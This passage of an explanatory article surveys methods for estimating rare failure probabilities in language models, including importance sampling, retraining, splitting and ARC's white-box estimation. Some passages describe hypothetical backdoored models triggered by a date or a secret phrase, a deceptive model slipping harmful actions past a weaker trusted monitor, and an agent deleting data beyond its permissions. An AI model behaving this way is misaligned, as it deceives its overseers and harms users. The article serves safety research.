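(1/k) Σ h(y_i) p(y_i)/q(y_i).

Angell and colleagues make the less safe version by *activation steering*. They calculate the difference between the network's average internal activity on unsafe and safe examples, then add a multiple of it to the network's activity while the model writes. To stay close to the original model, they mix the two models' next-word probabilities and can switch to the original after the first few words. They tune these settings on a tenth of the prompts. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001.

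For at least some models, most requests that look safe in a quick test have small failure probabilities of this kind. The table gives the full results of the repeated-sampling experiment from the first section, which used undisguised harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful when always choosing the likeliest word | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
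| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B had the best result, giving no harmful answer to 82% of the requests. But 10,000 harmless answers to each of these requests only show that the failure probability for that request is below about 0.03%.

Because the estimates took less compute, it was practical for Angell and colleagues to test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. Ordinary sampling can easily confirm the 28%, but one in eight million is far too small for the comparison with 10,000 plain samples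 to check.

They also used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a request with a failure probability above a given level, and the predictions were close. This gives forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues a measure of harm that doesn't depend on one fixed sentence. But the requests were reworded versions of the same 309, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of requests.

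### When the less safe model fails in the wrong way

Importance sampling is correct on average as long as the less safe model can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but any single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, A with probability one in a million and B with probability nine in a million, so its total failure rate is one in 100,000. The less safe model produces A half the time but B only once in 100,000 draws on average. In 1,000 draws, it will produce A about 500 times and, 99% of the time, won't produce B at all. The estimate is then about one in a million, which is ten times too low. If B does turn up once, the estimate jumps to about 0.0009, which is 90 times too high.

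A tester would have no warning of this. If the sample contains no B, the 500 failures all carry the same weight, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 3%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the observed weights can't show whether the sample has missed a type of failure, because the evidence would be in answers that were never sampled. The paper also points out that the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the bad behaviour to work out the steering direction, and that finding examples of a very rare failure is part of the original problem.

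Their own method retrains the model's weights to make the failure more common. It uses a score that can guide the model towards the failure before any failure has happened, and a penalty that discourages the model from concentrating on too few ways of failing. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the score could be the probability of a delete command. This score would also favour harmless attempts to delete data without the permissions, which wastes samples but does not bias the estimate. A score that overlooks one way of deleting data is more dangerous, because the penalty can't restore the missing way.

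Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events that required particular words to appear and had probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting training. On GPT-2 Small, 128 draws after training were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for events rarer than one in ten million. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event. But the tests used models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and events that a program can check, and harm is much harder to define.

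*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, without using a second one. The method pauses at intervals to shift the remaining sampling effort to the partial answers that look most likely to end in failure.

### Splitting one rare event into several likelier ones

The probability of a rare event is the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Six steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of one in a million, and each step is easy to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies this idea to prompts with a method called RareTrap. The method draws 1,000 random prompts, scores the model's answers for severity and keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe answers. It then makes small random changes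 to those prompts to produce 900 more, accepting a change only if the new answer is at least as severe as the mildest of the 100. The next step starts from the worst tenth of the new set. Reaching one in a million would take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 answers instead of millions.

The researchers estimated how often a model produces an extremely long answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first three steps ended at 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and each contributed a factor of 0.1. About a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335. The method used 3,700 answers and, unlike the steering and retraining methods, needed no access to the model's internal workings.

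The estimates hold only for an artificial set of prompts. RareTrap uses a small language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, and people rarely type anything like them. Replacing that small model changed some estimates by nearly two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the chance of an overlong answer was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models, not as forecasts of what users will see.

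They checked the method against plain sampling in four cases, and the averages agreed. The lowest probability they reported was about 0.0002, so the one-in-a-million example is still only a calculation. Besides length, the only behaviour they tested was endless repetition. Both suit the method because they increase by degrees, so the worst answers at one step can guide the next. This doesn't work for a model that behaves perfectly until it sees a secret phrase, because a prompt with most of the phrase gets the same harmless answer as a prompt with none of it.

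### Estimating a failure without finding one

All of these methods require observing failures, or at least milder versions of them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is looking for a method that does not. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of failure from the network's internal structure, an approach known as *white-box* estimation.

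Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. As Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains, about three million trials are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, while seeing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. This works only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

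ARC researcher Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but the model might detect an inconsistency, such as an implausible president. They could instead define a broad distribution of articles, with random values for the president's name and other details, in the hope that a tiny share would be convincing. If three neurons each check one detail, and the model behaves badly when all three are active, an estimator that analyses the network's internals could report a small but positive risk without anyone having to find a convincing article.

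Accurate estimation for arbitrary programs is at least NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists for it, but a rough estimate could be enough here. ARC expects a model that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe to cause one far more often than a harmless model does by accident, which would make the two easier to tell apart.

In the first experiments, methods that search for failures still did better. In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared the approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token after a random prompt was a particular target token. They chose target tokens for which the true probability of this was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method the computing time of about 65,000 trials, so plain sampling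 would almost always have returned zero.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that made the prompts more likely to lead to the chosen token. The best white-box method split the network's final internal state into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined them to turn a thousand real samples into a million artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, the recombination method came second, and a simple bell-curve fit was barely better than guessing a constant.

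ARC still expects searching to fail in the hardest cases. For example, nobody can feasibly find a text that a cryptographic hash function turns into a particular 256-bit number. But anyone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate that a random text has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing that number.

### Competing with sampling

ARC now measures its progress against the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that a deductive method can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random trials that use the same computing time, provided the method has a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation could be as large as the network and unreadable to people. ARC hopes to build it alongside ordinary training, which might double the computation.

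"Deductive" means the method is not allowed to generalize without a reason. If 100 random inputs all produce an output of 1, sampling gives an estimate close to 1 for the average output. A deductive method counts only those 100 inputs toward its estimate until it finds something in the network that would make the others behave the same way.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of a simple kind of network, with random weights and random inputs, without running it on any input. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, correlations and some more complex statistics of the network's activity. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth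 of the computation.

The new algorithm's advantage was greatest for rare events. With N trials, the standard error of an estimated small probability p is about √(p/N). When p is below 1/N, this error is larger than p, so sampling is less accurate than guessing zero. With computing time comparable to 5,695 trials, the algorithm had an error of less than 30% for probabilities around two in a million, which is 100 times smaller than 1/N.

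A trained network is harder because training gives the weights structure that the algorithm ignores. In an example from ARC, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two results match. The two results always match, but a method that summarizes each layer separately would treat them as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

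*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would extend it to trained networks, is still missing. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that the estimators also need a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages ChatGPT receives, which nobody can describe with a formula. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, again for networks with random weights.

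### The judge and the choice of prompts

A more efficient estimator can't correct errors made by the classifier that decides what counts as a failure. If a model fails once in a million answers and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, even an estimator with no sampling error gives a failure rate of 0.000101, about 100 times the true rate. Missed failures are harder to notice, because a kind of harm that the classifier never recognizes adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is.

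ARC's default plan is to have a weaker but trusted model examine each action a stronger model proposes, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger model. In principle, even a small chance that the trusted model recognizes a catastrophe would distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one. But if the stronger model knows of a harmful action that the trusted model has no chance of recognizing, it can take that action and still appear safe.

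The estimate also depends on the distribution of prompts. Angell and colleagues estimate risk for one prompt at a time, Jones and colleagues use prompts from a simulated attacker, and RareTrap and the ARC experiments use artificial inputs. None of these gives the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closer but misses rare failures, so a natural next step would be to apply importance sampling to replayed conversations.

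The mix of prompts can also change after the test. If no prompt becomes more than R times as common as it was in the test distribution, the failure probability can rise at most R-fold. A model with a failure probability of 10⁻¹² could face prompts a million times as common and still fail at most once in a million answers, so even probabilities that look too small to matter are worth estimating. But the bound is useless for prompts that the test distribution leaves out. In Hilton's example, a model could have a failure probability of zero on a test set with no articles from 2032, then start failing on everything once that year begins.

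Broader test distributions help, and ARC suggests adding noise to ordinary inputs or treating a red team's whole search process as the distribution. With the second approach, the goal is to estimate how likely the red team was to find a failure, even if it found none. ARC acknowledges that even a broader distribution may assign no probability to a trigger that testers can't reproduce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

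### Can developers train a model against the estimate?

If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, a developer can use gradient descent to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training the model not to produce them, so ARC regards it as essentially adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues did something similar, using a second model that learned to produce the first model's bad answers. Some methods only measure the risk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which splits rare events into steps within a transformer's internal activity, calls its method "diagnostic rather than defensive".

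A white-box estimate could in theory be used to penalize a failure that never occurs during training. If an estimator computed the failure's probability from the model's weights, the penalty would apply in full at every training step.

Wu and colleagues tried a small version of this. They trained a network with layers of 8 neurons to imitate a random network with layers of 16, using only their calculated estimate of the difference between the two. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. But the goal was to reduce an average error, so the experiment doesn't yet show that the method can remove a rare failure.

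Training against an estimate can also make it misleadingly low. In the example with two ways of failing, the less safe version almost always produces A, so training would remove A and leave B. The estimate would fall nearly to zero while 90% of the risk remained. Similarly, if a white-box estimator treats related parts of a network as independent, training could lower the estimate by moving the failure into a correlation that the estimator ignores. Forecasts from the ten riskiest prompts are the easiest to spoil, because fixing the model's behavior on only those ten changes the fitted line but hardly changes the model. After such training, the developer would need a new estimate from a method that the training did not use.
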